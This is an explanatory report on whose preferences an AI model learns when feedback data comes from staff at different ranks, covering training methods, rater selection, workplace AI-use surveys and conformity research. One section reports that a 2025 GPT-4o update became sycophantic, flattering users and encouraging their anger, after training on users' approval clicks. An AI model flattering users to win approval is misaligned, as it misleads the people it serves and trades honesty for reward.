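# Whose preferences win when feedback data comes from an organizational hierarchy

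## Feedback data, fine-tuning and the three things rank can mean

Feedback data consists of human judgments about a model's outputs, which developers use to train or test the model. AI laboratories developed the method on general chatbots, with paid raters. Other companies now use it for fine-tuning, which means further training an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of data, to fit it to their own work. The judgments then come from employees, contractors and outside experts, who hold different ranks in a hierarchy. Rank can mean setting the pay of others who judge the same outputs, knowing the subject better, or having the final say on what the company tells its customers.

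Few experiments have directly tested whose judgment the model ends up learning, and much of the relevant evidence comes from economics, psychology, law and medicine. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) lists among the field's open questions how the workplace of professional raters shapes the data, and whether raters follow their instructions or their own values.

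Microsoft already offers large customers of its office assistant, Copilot, a tuning service that trains private models on their own documents and feedback. If an answer about vacation policy gets positive feedback, training reinforces it, and if someone flags an answer for its tone, the model learns to avoid that pattern. Microsoft's *Frontier Tuning* (2026) introduced a newer service that applies reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to a firm's workflows and conventions. The accounting firm EY plans to give a tax agent tuned this way to 75,000 professionals. In November 2026 Microsoft opened the newer service to more customers and added tools for subject-matter experts.

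Formal position can matter before anyone gives feedback. In Microsoft's Copilot service, a customer's administrators control who can use tuning. By default, every licensed employee can, but administrators can restrict it to chosen people or groups, or switch it off. Under the restricted setting, everyone else must send in a request with a business justification.

### How a judgment becomes data

A rater is anyone whose judgment enters the feedback data, and a label is one recorded judgment by one rater on one item.

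| Form of feedback | What the rater does | What the developer can make of it |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Picks the better of two answers to the same request | A "chosen" and a "rejected" answer |
| Rating | Scores one answer, for example from 1 to 5, or clicks thumbs up or down | A measure of quality, or a pair that sets a high-scoring answer against a lower one |
| Edit | Rewrites the model's draft | An example to imitate, or a pair with the rewrite as "chosen" and the draft as "rejected" |
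| Approval | Passes or refuses a finished output | An example to imitate, or a yes/no label |
| Written criteria | Lists what a good answer must contain | A scoring sheet, or rubric, that another model applies to new answers |
| Correction to an automated judge | Overrules a grade that a model gave | Examples that bring the judge into line, and test items |

Comparisons are the usual way to teach a model preferences, because people find it easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. Raters often mark a scale that runs from "A is much better" to "B is much better". According to Lambert, training commonly discards the degree and keeps only the winner, so it treats a senior lawyer's slight preference and a trainee's strong one the same way. The winner may also be wrong, since raters only judge it better than the alternative.

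A few corrections to an automated judge, a language model that grades another model's answers, can have a large influence. Databricks' *Align LLM judges with human feedback*, a guide for corporate developers, describes a process in which experts in the business review and correct the judge's grades, and software then adjusts the judge to match. Ten graded examples are enough to start, though 50 to 100 work better, and Databricks says agreement with human graders improves by 30 to 50 percent. Whoever made those few dozen corrections has then set the standard for every answer the judge goes on to grade.

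The Databricks guide recommends including several experts, but its sample code for testing the judge reads only the first human grade it finds on each item and treats that grade as the truth. If a manager and a specialist grade the same item differently, whichever grade comes first in the records counts as correct. Preparing training data can concentrate influence in a similar way. Microsoft describes a method in which experts clean an entire dataset while labeling less than 10% of it.

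### From labels to a trained model

Supervised fine-tuning is the simplest training method. The developer collects requests paired with good answers, shows the model a request, and adjusts the model's internal numbers to make each successive piece of the good answer more probable. The developer does not train the model to predict the request, so it learns to write answers rather than requests. The procedure does not compare the answer with an alternative. If a department head rewrote every draft answer before it entered the collection, the model learns to write like the department head.

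Comparisons need something more, and the standard tool is a reward model: a second model that reads a request and an answer and outputs a single score. Developers train it with a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Here rA and rB are the scores of the two answers, and exp is the exponential function. Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance of winning. A one-point lead gives answer A a 73% chance, and a two-point lead gives it 88%. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten to both doesn't change it.

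The developer trains the reward model on the recorded winners. For each pair, the developer computes the probability that the current scores imply for the answer the rater chose, and uses the negative logarithm of that probability as a penalty. The penalty is 0.31 when the probability is 73% and 1.31 when it is only 27%. The developer adjusts the reward model step by step to reduce the total penalty. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. A further penalty keeps the language model from drifting too far from its starting point.

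Direct preference optimization, or DPO, uses the same pairs and skips the separate reward model. It rests on a piece of algebra. The objective just described is high reward minus a penalty for drift, and the best possible model under that objective has a known form. Solving that form for the reward gives

r = β × log(probability of the answer under the new model / probability under the old model) + a term that depends only on the request

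where β sets the weight of the drift penalty. The last term is the same for both answers, so it cancels when the Bradley-Terry formula subtracts one reward from the other. What is left applies to the language model directly. Training raises the chosen answer's probability, relative to the old model, by more than it raises the rejected answer's. As Lambert stresses, DPO still learns a reward model, only an implicit one.

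Neither method, in its standard form, has a term for who gave the label. *PEBS* (2026), a paper on raters who use scoring scales differently, describes how the usual training objective drops the rater's index when it pools everyone's preferences, though developers could keep it. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) reviews variants that estimate a reliability value for each rater, including Crowd-BT (2013). In one type, this value multiplies the score difference rA − rB. A value near zero makes the model treat the rater's choices as random, and a negative value makes it treat them as the reverse of the rater's actual preferences. A reliability value does not record the rater's rank or whether the rater felt free to disagree.

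The standard approach also assumes that a label reports what the rater prefers. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, challenge this by citing decades of survey research in which people answered questions they had no opinion on. They then tested two public datasets of ratings. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of the prompts they analyzed.

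That evidence concerns unstable opinions, not hierarchy. Deference, or giving a superior's known or guessed judgment in place of one's own, would probably be harder to detect this way. Ghafouri and colleagues look for people who answer equivalent questions differently, but an employee who always reports the manager's view answers them consistently.

### Gold labels, adjudicators and kappa

Developers often check a rater's labels by mixing in items that already have gold labels, which are labels the developers treat as correct, and counting how often the rater matches them. If the person who supplied the gold labels made a mistake, that mistake counts as the correct answer.

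The other check compares raters with one another. Raw agreement can mislead when one answer is far more common than the rest, so the usual statistic, kappa, subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two clerks each approve 90 of 100 drafts, and their verdicts match on 90. Chance alone would produce about 82 matches (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82). Kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Here it is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44, which is much weaker agreement than 90% suggests. The same verdicts would give the same kappa whether the clerks each recognized a good draft or each guessed what their boss would say.

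When raters disagree, the developer needs an aggregation rule to turn their labels into one training signal. Majority vote is a common rule. Another is to have an adjudicator decide the final label. The adjudicator may have examined the item more carefully than the other raters or may simply outrank them, and the final label looks the same in both cases.

### What comes with rank

Rank is a person's formal position in an organization. It tends to come with other things, which are very different reasons to favor a senior person's label over a conflicting one.

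Knowledge is the most respectable of the three things rank can mean. Companies promote people partly for competence, and a partner in a tax practice has usually seen more cases than a first-year associate. That is a reason to trust the partner's labels on matters the partner knows, but not on everything. People low in the hierarchy also know a lot, and a clerk who processes refunds all day may well know the refund rules better than the director does.

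Control over other people's pay and prospects is different because it gives a subordinate a reason to say what the boss says, but no reason to think the boss is right. The subordinate changes the label they give without changing what they believe.

Rank can also mean the right to decide for the organization. If the person who decides whether the company's assistant may offer discounts says no, it may not offer them, even if half the staff consider that a mistake. When this person labels a response, they are setting the policy, not just reporting on it.

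A compliance officer may have the final say over a sentence in an advertisement but no influence on the copywriter's bonus. A new manager may control the performance reviews of ten people and understand the work less well than any of them. A job title stored next to each label does not distinguish authority over the content from power over colleagues' careers or expertise in the work, and most training methods would ignore the title anyway.

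### When copying the boss is the job

Whether a rater should copy a superior depends on the rater's role. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three possible roles, which the literature on human feedback mostly leaves unstated. The argument is philosophical, and its examples are training projects at AI laboratories and in academic research, so applying it to line managers and their staff is an extrapolation.

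In the first role, extension, raters apply the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to judge. The right label is the one the designers would have given, and the designers may overrule any rater. OpenAI's InstructGPT project of 2022 worked this way. Its researchers wrote that they were "aligning to our preferences", and they used 75% agreement with their own labels as a soft cutoff in choosing raters.

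Raters in the evidence role report independently on something that doesn't depend on the designers' wishes. This may be a fact, such as whether a dosage is correct, or what a community finds offensive. Coyne places a 2022 Anthropic project in this role because the company let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit and did not filter them by agreement. In the authority role, the designers must follow the labels because of who the raters are, whether or not the raters have found a correct answer.

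Suppose a bank tunes an assistant to draft replies to customers who dispute a charge. The head of the disputes department likes short replies without an apology, and believes that customers have 60 days to file, but the bank's limit is 90. The five clerks who rate the drafts all know the head's opinions.

The clerks should copy the head's preferences on tone. No fact settles whether the bank ought to apologize, the head has the right to choose a house style, and a clerk who labels by personal taste only adds noise. Coyne reaches a similar view about style, arguing that a company effectively has a property right in it because how its own system talks to people affects its reputation.

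On the deadline, the same habit does damage. Suppose that on factual questions like this one, each clerk is right 70% of the time, independently of the others, and the head is right 80% of the time. A majority of the five clerks is then right about 84% of the time, more often than the head. Real colleagues share training and habits, so their errors overlap and the gain from asking five of them is smaller. If all five defer, the majority is right exactly as often as the head, because the five labels record one person's opinion. The clerks then agree perfectly, and if the head also wrote the gold labels, every clerk gets a perfect score.

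The head might reply that both matters belong to the department, so the clerks should follow the head on both. Coyne answers that a designer's preference can itself refer to a fact. Presumably the head wants the assistant to give customers the right deadline, whether or not that is 60 days, so a clerk who serves that wish will mark the 60-day reply as wrong. Where preferences have this form, the company should pick raters for their knowledge of the rules, not for their sense of the head's opinions.

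Clerks can only do this if they know which job they have. Coyne contrasts questions such as "Which best fits company policy?", which call for extension, with questions that begin "Given what you know", which call for evidence. If the bank just asks whether a reply is good, some clerks will answer from policy and others from knowledge or taste, and nobody can tell afterward which labels came from which.

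### Authority inside a company

The authority role is a poor fit for a boss's decisions in a company. Coyne requires the raters to be a random or representative sample of the population, and the designers or their organization must probably also consent to the raters' authority, which makes the raters a kind of small legislature. The bank's clerks meet neither condition. The bank hired them to do a job, and the customers who have to live with the answers are not represented. The bank appointed the head to make decisions for the clerks, whereas Coyne's raters have authority over the people who build the system. A clerk who labels according to the head's decision is therefore in the extension role.

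Part of the argument carries over. Coyne points out that organizations can delegate authority to a role, and even submit to that authority themselves, as governments do when they set up independent agencies. A compliance officer whose refusal binds the sales director has this kind of authority. But the authority comes only from delegation, and the officer represents nobody, so it supports following the officer's labels within their remit but doesn't support a vote among raters.

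A closer match would be a staff panel that the company picks by lot to decide how an internal assistant answers questions about absent colleagues. Management would have to commit to the result in advance. One objection is that raters answer to the people who set up the process and so cannot hold authority over them. Coyne replies that designers can fix the rules and then not interfere. That reply may be weaker in a firm, because the panel's members go back the next day to managers who set their pay.

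A company also cannot treat its raters as an authority while controlling their judgments. Selecting raters who agree with the designers, coaching them with worked examples and overruling them when they deviate all suppress the independence that authority needs. Coyne warns of "responsibility laundering", in which a developer advertises the judgment of experts or representatives while keeping control. If a company did this, the staff on the panel would take part of the blame for outputs that management had chosen.

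## Which employees give feedback, and how much raters differ

Employees who lack access to the company's AI tool, or who aren't asked to rate its answers, have no influence on what the model learns. Recent surveys show that AI use at work rises steeply with job level. This is only indirect evidence of who gives feedback, but people have to use the tool to give everyday feedback.

### AI use by job level

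Gallup's *AI and Workplace Productivity* reports that about half of leaders used AI at work at least a few times a week in the second quarter of 2026, compared with about a quarter of individual contributors, who manage nobody. The figures come from a survey of a random sample of US employees.

Part of this gap comes from the kind of work people do, because leaders more often have desk jobs. Kemp reports in *Frequent Use of AI in the Workplace Continued to Rise in Q4* that 40% of employees who could do their jobs remotely used AI frequently at the end of 2025, compared with 17% of those who couldn't. Access to AI tools doesn't explain all of the gap either. In a February 2026 survey of 23,717 US employees, Kemp finds a gap even within organizations that provide the tools (*AI in the Workplace*). An international survey of 11,749 people by the consulting firm BCG, *AI at Work* (2026), found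 much higher use at every level, but the levels ranked in the same order.

| Survey | Frequent users among leaders | Among managers | Among staff who manage nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, 2023 | 17% | 15% | 9% |
| Gallup, second quarter of 2026 | 51% | 36% | 26% |
| Kemp, February 2026, only where employers provide AI tools | 67% | 52% | 46% |
| BCG, 2025 | 85% | 78% | 51% |
| BCG, 2026 | 93% | 88% | 74% |

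The surveys show opposite trends. In BCG's data the gap between leaders and front-line staff shrank from 34 percentage points to 19 in a year, while in Gallup's it grew from 8 points in 2023 to 25 in 2026. BCG's front-line group includes only white-collar employees, whereas Gallup also counts warehouse and shop workers. BCG's leaders were also already close to 100%, so they had little room to rise. But the ratio in Gallup's data hardly changed, with leaders about twice as likely as individual contributors to be frequent users in both years.

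For hourly workers, the obstacle is often access. Firstup, which sells employee-communication software, surveyed more than 6,000 employees in North America and the UK in early 2026. Of the North American hourly workers, 60% had never used AI tools at work, and when Firstup asked why, 64% said they had no access. Lack of interest is a poor explanation, since 42% of the hourly workers thought AI could improve workplace communication, compared with 30% of office workers. In *Better Together* (2025), a survey of shift workers in the US, the UK and Australia by the scheduling-software company Deputy, only 15% said their employer had consulted them before introducing AI tools (Allwork.Space, 2025). Both companies sell to employers of such workers and have an interest in the problem, but a survey by the firm Perceptyx is consistent with their findings. In that survey, 81% of executives understood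 how their company chose its AI tools, compared with 47% of individual contributors (HCAMag, *Executives, managers far more likely to use AI than individual contributors*).

Some employees choose not to use AI. Kemp found that where employers provided AI tools, 43% of non-users were ethically opposed to using AI, compared with 25% of infrequent users, and 39% of non-users didn't believe it could help with their work. Feedback collected only from users therefore misses many of the people with the strongest objections, including some who may know why the tool fails at their job.

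Managers also seem to influence which of their subordinates take part. In organizations that had adopted AI, 78% of employees who strongly agreed that their manager supported its use were frequent users, against 44% of everyone else. Makridis (2026), in *The Organizational Transmission of AI*, followed more than 30,000 members of Gallup's panel from 2023 to early 2026. Employees who said their organization had a clear AI strategy were about 27 percentage points more likely to be frequent users, after adjustment for demographics and workplace practices. Keen users may notice the strategy more, so this doesn't prove that managers cause the difference. If they do, they can shape the feedback data by influencing who uses AI, even if they label nothing themselves.

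Senior staff use AI more often than other employees, but not by enough to make them the main source of feedback data. In a company with 50 leaders, 150 managers and 800 other employees, Gallup's 2026 rates would give about 288 frequent users. Leaders would make up 9% of those users and 5% of the workforce, while the 800 other employees would make up 72% of the users and 80% of the workforce. If senior people dominate this company's feedback, the main reason is probably how the company collects it.

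### Requested, voluntary and recorded feedback

When a company asks employees to rate answers, the person who writes the invitation list decides whether to balance the group by department and job level or invite only recognized experts. Rating also takes working hours, so a specialist whose supervisor won't release them for an afternoon contributes no ratings, even if invited.

Any employee who uses the tool can give voluntary feedback, such as a thumbs up or down, but only those who have an opinion about the answer and bother to click do so. The company therefore learns most from the people who click most often. Rank matters less than habit and enthusiasm, and a junior employee's click usually counts the same as a director's.

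Companies can also record feedback that people don't intend to give, such as the edits they make to a draft, whether they approve it, and how long they keep using the tool. There is plenty to record, since 52% of BCG's respondents agreed that AI had increased the time they spend reviewing and correcting its output. This kind of feedback probably favors senior people most, because they tend to make the last edit. If an associate corrects a model's draft and a partner then rewrites it before it goes to the client, the final version keeps the associate's corrections only where the partner left them alone.

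The requests that raters judge also come from use of the tool. If executives and lawyers write most of them, even a balanced panel will spend most of its time on their problems.

### How far background changes a label

Unequal participation would matter little if everyone gave the same labels. The best evidence on how much people differ comes from studies of demographic background, mostly with paid online raters who judged offensive or unsafe text. Applying their findings to job level means extrapolating from demographic traits.

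For *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (2023), Pei and Jurgens recruited 1,484 raters to match the US population by sex, age and race, and collected 45,000 labels from them in a dataset called POPQUORN. In one task, 262 raters scored Reddit comments for offensiveness from 1 to 5. Black raters scored the same comment about 0.29 points higher than White raters did, and people aged 60 to 64 scored it about 0.31 points higher than people aged 18 to 25. Men's and women's scores did not differ significantly.

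Google's DICES dataset allows closer comparison because every rater judged the same 350 chatbot conversations on 16 safety criteria. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, recruited 123 US raters across 12 combinations of age group and ethnicity, and removed 19 for poor-quality work. That left 104 raters per conversation, where most projects use three to five. Groups differed in how much their members agreed with one another, though the ranking depended on the measure. Latine raters agreed most by one statistic, and White raters by two others.

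These differences are real but small compared with the differences between individuals. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, calculated how much of the variation in labels on the same item each demographic trait explains. No single trait explained more than 1.7% of that variation in DICES, 2.6% in POPQUORN or 6.2% in D3CODE, a third dataset. Two raters from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than two from different groups, while overall agreement was between 63% and 71%.

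Wang and colleagues describe each label as a sum:

label = average judgment of the item + shift for the rater's group + remainder particular to the rater

The remainder is large, so one person's label is hard to predict from their group. Averaging over raters shrinks the remainder but doesn't shrink the group shifts in the same way. If raters' remainders are independent and each has variance σ², the average over n raters has variance σ²/n, so with 100 raters the variance falls to a hundredth of σ².

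They tested the idea by asking language models to predict labels with and without the rater's demographic profile. For models given instructions but no extra training, the profile barely improved predictions of individual raters' labels. Balanced accuracy, which gives both answers equal weight, rose from 58.7% to 58.8%. When models predicted the average judgment of all raters on an item, adding the profile and explicit reasoning about it cut the mean squared error by a third, from 0.191 to 0.128.

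The model also starts out closer to some people's views than to others'. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026) compared language models' content-moderation judgments with those of ten demographic groups. With three of the four datasets used to profile them, the models were closest to women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania and furthest from men aged 18 to 30 from sub-Saharan Africa. People whose views are far from the model's initial views probably have to give more feedback to change the model.

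### Learning the person instead of the group

If a company wanted its model to account for who gave each label, it could give the model either the rater's traits or the rater's identity. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) compared the two in *Beyond Demographics*. They combined five datasets, including POPQUORN and DICES, into 147,648 labels from 2,614 raters on intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety and sentiment. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, an openly available language model, to predict the rating a particular person gave a particular text. The model had the same kind of output layer as current reward models.

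Some versions of the model received only the text. Others also received the rater's age, gender, race and education, an arbitrary number identifying the rater, or both. The traits slightly improved predictions for new texts judged by raters who were in the training data, and the number improved them much more. Using both was not substantially different from using the number alone.

The gains disappeared on raters the model had never seen. An unfamiliar identification number can't help, but traits should have helped if the model had learned how older or more educated people tend to judge. They gave almost no improvement over the text alone. Orlikowski and colleagues found that the model had instead used traits to recognize individual raters. When they compared two groups of familiar raters, traits helped mainly with people whose combination of traits was unique, and hardly at all with people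 whose profile was common.

This fits the results of Wang and colleagues, because Orlikowski and colleagues scored predictions of individual ratings, and individuals differ much more than groups do. Orlikowski and colleagues also tested mainly one family of models, and only on US raters.

### What this implies for job level

These datasets seldom record rank. The only traits that all five of Orlikowski's datasets record are age, gender, race and education, and education is the closest to job level. In POPQUORN, education had no significant effect on offensiveness ratings, but it did have a significant effect on a reading task with correct answers, where raters with a graduate degree scored 0.06 higher on a 0-to-1 scale than those with a high-school degree. Education is a weak stand-in for seniority, but the pattern suggests that seniority may affect accuracy on some tasks without affecting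 taste.

The effect of rank probably depends on what is being rated. Orlikowski and colleagues note that background seems to matter most when it matches the content, as when LGBTQ raters judge homophobic text. By analogy, managers and staff may agree about whether a meeting summary is clear but disagree about how an assistant should answer questions on unpaid overtime. In *Label from Somewhere*, Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026) asked 30 crowd workers to judge the fairness of short texts and say which parts of their background felt relevant each time. The relevant parts changed from one text to the next. Arzberger and colleagues criticize DICES, POPQUORN and PRISM (a dataset of preferences among chatbot answers) for storing each rater's traits as fixed facts. A company that stores a job title next to each label has the same problem, because the title may explain a rater's view of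 the overtime answer but be irrelevant to their view of the summary.

Job titles also come close to identifying individual people. A company has one finance director and perhaps two regional managers, so a model that sees titles may learn the habits of those three people and nothing about finance directors or regional managers in general. When the finance director leaves, the model could keep applying the old director's preferences to the new one.

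A small effect of rank can change which answer wins. Suppose 60% of managers and 45% of clerks prefer a curt reply to a warm one. In a workforce with nine clerks for every manager, 46.5% prefer the curt reply, so the warm one wins. If managers make up half the raters, 52.5% of raters prefer the curt reply, so it wins. Rank explains only about 2% of the variation in those raters' labels, similar to the demographic traits in DICES and POPQUORN. Collecting more labels from the same mix of people averages out individual differences but doesn't remove the tilt toward managers.

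Most raters in these studies judged alone, without seeing a superior's opinion. The studies therefore measure differences in what people think, and pressure from superiors would be an additional influence on their ratings.

### How OpenAI chose the InstructGPT raters

The way raters are selected can favor the people in charge before training starts, as in OpenAI's InstructGPT project, which hired about 40 contractors. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that the researchers first labeled test items themselves, then measured how often each candidate agreed with them on flagging sensitive text and on ranking answers, with a 75% cutoff for each. They also graded candidates' written replies to delicate requests and asked which topics or cultural groups the candidates felt able to judge. If a company copied this method, a clerk who honestly disagreed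 with the project lead on 30% of the test items would miss the cutoff.

The team said the model learned the preferences of the contractors, which depended partly on their instructions, on who gave them, and on "the context in which they received them (as a paid job)". It also named the researchers, who wrote the instructions and answered questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. OpenAI's customers had influence because they wrote most of the requests for which contractors compared answers, although the team capped these at 200 per user. The customer waiting list had started with OpenAI employees, which biased the group toward their networks. The team did not claim that any of these people were the right source of preferences.

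Individual contractors could have considerable influence on particular requests. A contractor ranked four to nine answers at a time, and a ranking of nine yields 36 comparisons. To save money, the team had only one person label most comparisons.

To check whether the model pleased only the contractors who had passed the screening, the team hired others from the same vendors without screening them. These contractors also strongly preferred InstructGPT to the older GPT-3, and they agreed with one another 77% of the time, compared with 73% for the screened group. In another test, the team divided its training raters into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The reward models predicted the choices of raters they had learned from with 72.4% accuracy, and those of the group left out with 69.6%. Which contractors were in the pool therefore made little difference. These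 tests don't show whether customers or the people affected by the answers would have chosen differently.

Screening raters by agreement has since become common. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) describes agreement with experts as a standard criterion for keeping raters, and *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) describes researchers selecting people with high agreement as "super raters". Crowd raters and experts can differ systematically, so this screening can change the opinions in the pool as well as remove careless work. *Labeling In Their Shoes* (Kwon, Clark and colleagues, 2025) found such differences for sexist content.

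### When user signals outweighed expert doubts

A large number of ordinary users can also outweigh a few experts. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged their anger.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Its early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The clicks probably made the sycophancy worse, because users sometimes favor answers that agree with them.

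Before OpenAI launched the update, automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers, experienced model designers who spend time with each new model, said that its behavior "felt" slightly off. They did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI launched the update because of users' positive signals, and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

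People at OpenAI decided to train the model on users' clicks, and then to give users' approval more weight than the testers' doubts, so this was not simply a crowd outvoting its superiors. The testers had expertise, but neither they nor the users had the power to decide on the launch, and OpenAI doesn't give the testers' rank. Several changes went into the update at once, so nobody can say how much of the sycophancy came from the clicks alone. OpenAI has since committed to blocking a launch over problems with a model's behavior, even when the only evidence is testers' impressions and the user data looks good.

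## Why people report their superior's view instead of their own

An employee who rates a model's answers often knows the boss's opinion of those answers from a meeting, a memo or a grade already showing on the screen. The employee may then give the boss's view as their own. Psychologists distinguish two kinds of influence that can lead to this, following Deutsch and Gerard's *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (1955). Normative influence is pressure to meet other people's expectations, and informational influence is the use of other people's judgments as evidence about the world. Deutsch and Gerard noted that the two commonly occur together.

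Suppose the head of a bank's disputes department believes customers have 60 days to file, when the limit is 90. One clerk knows the limit but marks a reply that says 60 days as correct because the head writes the clerk's performance review. Another clerk vaguely remembers 90 days but assumes the head must know, and gives the reply the same label. If the bank made the ratings anonymous, the clerk who worries about the review could safely mark the reply as wrong, but the clerk who trusts the head would still mark it as correct.

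Both clerks are deferring. Conformity is a broader term for moving one's stated judgment toward other people's, whatever their rank. Most of the classic experiments measured conformity among peers, so they are evidence about deference to a boss only by analogy.

### Conformity among equals

In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked college students which of three lines matched a fourth. He had secretly told the other members of each student's group to name the same wrong line in 12 of the 18 rounds. The 123 students went along with the group in 36.8% of those rounds, although people who judge the lines alone are wrong less than 1% of the time (Asch, 1955, *Opinions and Social Pressure*). About a quarter of the students never gave in, and some gave in nearly every time.

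Students erred 3.6% of the time against one opponent, 13.6% against two and 31.8% against three, but larger majorities added little. Breaking the group's unanimity made a bigger difference. When one other person gave correct answers, errors fell to a quarter of their earlier level. Errors also fell, to 9%, when a dissenter picked a line that was even further off than the majority's choice, so hearing someone disagree helped students even when that person was wrong.

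Asch interviewed the students afterward, and their explanations fit both kinds of influence. Some had concluded "I am wrong, they are right", while others went along so as not to spoil the experimenter's results. All the students who gave in underestimated how often they had done so. If a company asked its raters how often they defer, they would probably underestimate it too.

Deutsch and Gerard changed the procedure to separate the pressure to please others from the use of their answers as information. Each student faced 24 rounds in which three others gave the same wrong answer. Students who sat with the others and spoke aloud repeated the wrong answer 7.08 times on average. Students who sat behind partitions and answered by pressing a button repeated it 5.92 times. Anonymity should remove much of the pressure to please, so Deutsch and Gerard conclude that students also took the others'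 answers as information. But some students hadn't realized that nobody could identify their answers, so full anonymity might have lowered the average further.

In another version, they offered theater tickets to every member of the five most accurate groups out of twenty. The students still answered behind partitions, but the average rose to 12.47 errors. Seven of the 15 students in this version mentioned feeling an obligation to the group, while none of the students without a group prize did. A bonus for a rating team's overall accuracy could also reduce accuracy if colleagues feel that disagreeing lets the team down.

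Writing down an answer first greatly reduced conformity. Students behind partitions who wrote their own judgment on paper before seeing the others' answers averaged 1.37 errors. Those who wrote it on an erasable pad and wiped it after each round averaged 3.90. Deutsch and Gerard suspect that the students with paper felt that someone might read what they wrote, which gave them a reason to stick to their first answer.

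More recent experiments have produced similar figures. *The power of social influence* (Franzen and Mader, 2023) repeated Asch's experiment with 210 people at the University of Bern and found an error rate of 33%. It cites a meta-analysis of 44 close replications in which the average error rate was 25%. The study also asked political questions, such as whether Swiss trade unions should have more power, and found a conformity rate of 38%. Judging a model's tone is more like answering those questions than comparing lines, because no measurement can settle the answer.

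Paying for correct answers lowered the error rate in Bern to 25%, but payment may have the opposite effect when the question is hard. Franzen and Mader describe an experiment by Baron and colleagues in which a cash prize for accuracy roughly halved conformity on an easy task and increased it on a difficult one. In another experiment, 391 people answered trivia questions online while seeing the most popular answer, and payment made them follow it more. Informational influence would predict this, because someone who wants the money but doesn't know the answer should take the best available hint. Raters paid for accuracy may therefore contradict their colleagues more on easy items and copy them more on hard ones.

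### Pay that depends on the manager's opinion

The people who misled these students did not control the students' pay. In *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, Prendergast (1993) models a workplace in which a supervisor does. The firm relies on the supervisor's subjective evaluation to judge a worker's performance. It needs to reward effort, but a reward based on that evaluation also gives the worker a reason to agree with the supervisor.

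*Why Yes Men*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, summarizes the mechanism. A boss has a rough estimate of some number, and an employee can work to get a better one. If nobody will ever learn the true number, the boss can only reward the employee for coming close to the boss's own estimate. The employee then gains by finding out what the boss thinks and reporting it, although this tells the boss nothing new.

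Some invented numbers show how large the effect can be. Suppose a rater scores a draft reply, and the rater's pay falls with the squared distance between the rater's score and the manager's. The best strategy is then to report the score that the manager can be expected to give, on average. The rater begins with no idea of the draft's quality. After reading it, the rater would give it a 4, but the manager's remarks suggest that the manager would give it an 8. Each of these involves some error:

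manager's score = true quality + manager's error

rater's impression = true quality + rater's error

rater's guess about the manager = manager's score + guessing error

Let the three errors be independent, each with variance 1. As a guide to the manager's score, the rater's impression is off by both the rater's error and the manager's, so its variance is 2. The guess about the manager is off only by the guessing error, so its variance is 1. The best forecast weights each in proportion to one divided by its variance, which gives the impression a third of the weight and the guess two-thirds:

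forecast of the manager's score = (1/3 × 4) + (2/3 × 8) = 4/3 + 16/3 = 6.67

A rater who only wanted to be right would also give weight to the manager's view, but less. As estimates of the true quality, the rater's impression has variance 1 and the guess at the manager's view has variance 2, so the weights are reversed and the best estimate is 5.33. Informational influence therefore moves the score from 4 to 5.33, and the pay scheme moves it from 5.33 to 6.67. If the rater has no idea what the manager thinks, the rater's own impression is also the best forecast of the manager's score, and the report returns to 4.

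Greater skill doesn't solve the problem. A rater who knew for certain that the draft deserved a 4 would still report 6, because the manager seems to disagree. The company can't infer a rater's opinion from the report either. Another rater who privately gives the draft an 8 and guesses that the manager would give it a 6 also reports 6.67, so two people with very different opinions produce the same label.

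The scheme also encourages raters to study the manager's remarks when they should be studying the draft. A rater who relies only on an ordinary impression of the draft predicts the manager's score with an average squared error of 2. Learning the draft's true quality exactly would reduce the error to 1, but so would skipping the draft and guessing the score from the manager's remarks, which takes much less work.

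Prendergast concludes that firms may do better to keep workers honest by giving up incentive pay. A rater on a fixed salary has no financial reason to echo the manager, but also has less reason to read the draft carefully. Prendergast also finds that the incentive to conform makes centralized decisions more likely, presumably because consulting people who repeat the boss's view is less useful.

Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, argue that firms don't have to choose between effort and honesty, because a well-designed contract can secure both. Nyman and Cummins, in *Yes-Men in Tournaments*, study employees competing for promotion and find that they become yes-men when the supervisor starts with a strong opinion and little information arrives later. In their model, the firm may respond by strengthening the incentive and making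 the promotion more valuable, whereas Prendergast would weaken the incentive.

All of this is theory, and these economists did not measure anyone's labels, but feedback work often meets the theory's conditions. A company may eventually learn whether an answer about a filing deadline was right, but it will probably never learn whether a reply was "warm enough". If it keeps only the raters whose labels match the manager's, it rewards them for agreeing with the manager.

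The theory explains bosses' behavior less well. Overcoming Bias points out that a boss who wanted honest estimates would hide their own opinion until the last moment, whereas real bosses surrounded by yes-men usually make their opinions clear. They may do this to show that they dominate their subordinates, or because their own bosses may think less of a manager whose staff all disagree with them. If the second explanation is right, a manager whose superiors will see the team's labels has a reason to let the team know the desired answer in advance.

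### Copying a senior who is probably right

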